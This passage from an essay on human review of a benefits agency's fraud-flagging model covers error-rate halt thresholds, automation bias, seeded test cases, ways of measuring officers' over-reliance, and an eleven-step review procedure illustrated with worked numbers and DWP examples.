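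| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use and monitor it | A flag is a reason to request payslips |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend reliance, investigate how far the problem extends and reconsider past decisions | The form asked for take-home pay, but the tax office recorded pay before tax |

Staff need to see these limits while they work. If a flag justifies only a request for payslips, their screens shouldn't label the claimant a suspected fraudster. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that Validity Cases improve decisions, and that producing more documents isn't evidence of better decisions.

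Correcting one file can reveal mistakes in others. If a claimant's flag came from a faulty name match, the agency should reopen every finding that relied on the same matching rule, without waiting for appeals. It should also notify anyone who received those findings, such as debt collectors.

The agency should be careful about training the next model on its officers' decisions. The hurried officer from the earlier example confirmed 563 flags, of which 392 were wrong. If the agency treated them all as examples of fraud, about 70% of those examples would be honest claimants. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that people's biases can compound a model's errors and create a feedback loop. To limit this, the agency could train the model only on cases where someone had established the facts without seeing the score, include some randomly chosen unflagged claims, and test each new version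 on files kept out of training.

### Interruption and the cost of delay

An officer should be able to put a single case on hold, and a named senior official should be able to stop the agency from relying on the model altogether. Chiodo and colleagues think that people who can only halt a process are especially prone to fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage. Agreeing in advance on what should trigger a halt would therefore help.

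For example, an agency that expects 10% of its fraud findings to be wrong could thoroughly reinvestigate 100 random findings a month and suspend the model if it finds 18 or more mistakes. If the true error rate stayed at 10%, the agency would suspend the model by chance about once in 100 months. If the rate rose to 25%, the agency would notice within a month about 96% of the time. No calculation is needed if the tax office changes what it records. The agency should then stop using the affected flags until it has checked that they still mean the same thing.

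A hold lets a claimant keep his money for longer if the agency is demanding repayment of a debt, but makes him wait if he has applied for a payment. The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* counts late payment of the requests that the model refers among the model's effects on claimants. According to the assessment, the department gave new claimants 1.4 million advances in 2024 to 2025, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

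Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that over three years staff rejected around 7,000 requests the model had flagged as high-risk, directly saving less than £5 million, or less than about £715 per rejected request. Judging whether the delays were worthwhile would also require knowing how many honest people waited and for how long. If two-thirds of the held requests were honest, for instance, DWP would have delayed two honest requests for every fraudulent one it stopped.

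Before it suspends the model, an agency should know what will happen to pending cases. It could continue with cases where payslips support the claim without the model's help, put other debt letters on hold, and pay urgent requests unless an officer finds, within a few days, a specific reason not to.

### Measuring whether review works

An external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this raises questions about whether the police were exercising independent judgement, but we can't answer them from this figure. Suppose a system is right about 950 of 1,000 cases. Officers would agree with it 95% of the time whether they reversed only its 50 mistakes or reversed 50 results at random, but at random they would correct only two or three mistakes and introduce 47 or 48 new ones.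 Similarly, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people can perform well by merely complying with everything an accurate system recommends.

Recording the officer's first judgement gives the agency more evidence of whether she relies on the model. If she already agreed with the model, there is no way to tell whether she relied on it. If they disagreed and one was right, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* distinguishes four outcomes, according to whether her first answer was correct and whether she changed it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures how often people's final answers are correct when they initially disagreed with the AI.

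Measures of over-reliance also differ. Suppose a model is wrong about 100 files. Before seeing its output, the officer makes the same mistake in 40 of them and answers correctly in the other 60, but she then switches to the model's answer in 15 of those 60. *From Text to Trust* would count all 55 files in which she ends up agreeing with the model, a rate of 55%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) would count only the 15 switches among the 60 initial disagreements, a rate of 25%. The agency needs the 55% for the likelihood ratio, because it is the rate at which she confirms wrong outputs. The 25% helps with diagnosis, because it separates the switches, which the agency might reduce by changing how she sees the output, from the 40 initial mistakes, which need better evidence or training.

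One way to find her confirmation rates is to seed her work with cases whose answers are known. Airport security already uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS thinks this can keep people alert when real failures are rare, though it gives no figures for the improvement. A benefits agency could create similar tests from old, thoroughly investigated files. The tests would need to include correct flags as well as wrong ones, or an officer could pass by rejecting everything. They would also need enough cases, because if she confirms 20% of the seeded wrong flags, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 20 such flags and under 6 with 200.

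Seeded cases test only for mistakes that somebody thought to include, so the agency should also reinvestigate random samples of the real flags that officers confirmed and of those they cleared. If it reinvestigated only the confirmed flags, it could learn how many were wrong but not how many frauds the officers had cleared.

To find the frauds that the model missed, the agency needs to review a sample of unflagged claims. In the earlier example, 20 of the 9,330 unflagged claims were fraudulent. A random sample of 500 would contain about one fraud on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. The agency would learn more by sampling heavily from claims just below the flagging threshold, as long as it adjusted for the uneven sampling when estimating the total number of missed frauds.

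DWP compares its model for advances with a stratified random sample assessed by human decision-makers. DWP says that in 2024/25 the model was around three times more effective than this sample at identifying fraud risk. This is evidence that the model does better than random selection, but it doesn't show what share of its flags were correct. For example, if 5% of randomly selected requests were fraudulent, a model three times as effective would be correct in 15% of its flags. The comparison also depends on how accurate the human decisions were.

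### A review for the fraud flag

The benefits agency could combine these measures in the following procedure. Fairness would justify keeping the steps marked † even if they did not improve accuracy.

1. **Separate the claims.** The agency writes a Validity Case for each of three claims: that the records differ, that it overpaid the claimant, and that he deceived it. It names the person who can suspend the model.
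2. **Run automatic checks.** A program requests payroll records, checks names and dates, and makes sure that it is comparing the same kind of pay. It removes flags that these checks explain.
3. **Keep paying the claimant.†** His existing payments continue while the agency investigates.
4. **Prepare a blind queue.** Officers receive the remaining flags mixed with random unflagged claims and a few seeded files, but no scores.
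5. **Get a first judgement.** An officer reads the letters, asks the claimant about his work, and records her view of each claim with her reasons. She then sees why the model flagged the file and records whether she has changed her mind.
6. **Get a second reading.** Before the agency accuses anyone of deception, another officer judges the evidence without seeing her colleague's conclusion. If they disagree, the agency gathers more evidence or limits the claim to overpayment.
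7. **Let the claimant answer.†** The agency shows him its evidence and provisional finding in plain language, and gives him time and help to respond.
8. **Give reasons and an appeal.†** The final letter names the official responsible, and anyone hearing an appeal must have taken no part in the original decision.
9. **Put mistakes right.†** The agency returns money, corrects its records, informs debt collectors and reopens similar cases.
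10. **Measure the review.** It uses seeded files and random reinvestigations to estimate how often officers confirm correct and incorrect flags, and suspends the model if the findings reach the agreed limit.
11. **Compare groups.†** It checks who faces more flags, delays and mistaken findings. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in one of its models, though the department said it had no immediate concerns of unfair treatment.

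In the earlier example, 180 of the 670 flags were correct and 490 were wrong. Suppose the automatic checks remove 300 wrong flags and no correct ones, leaving 370 for the officers to review. The remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, so suppose the first officer confirms 90% of the correct flags and 30% of the wrong ones, and the second does the same with the flags the first confirmed. That leaves about 146 correct findings of deception and 17 wrong ones, so almost 90% are correct. If the claimants' answers then clear ten of the 17 innocent people and four of the 146 guilty ones, that share rises to 95%.

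These rates are invented, and the agency would have to measure its own. Even at these rates, it establishes deception in only 142 of the 200 frauds. It may still be able to recover some of the money in the other 58 without proving deception.
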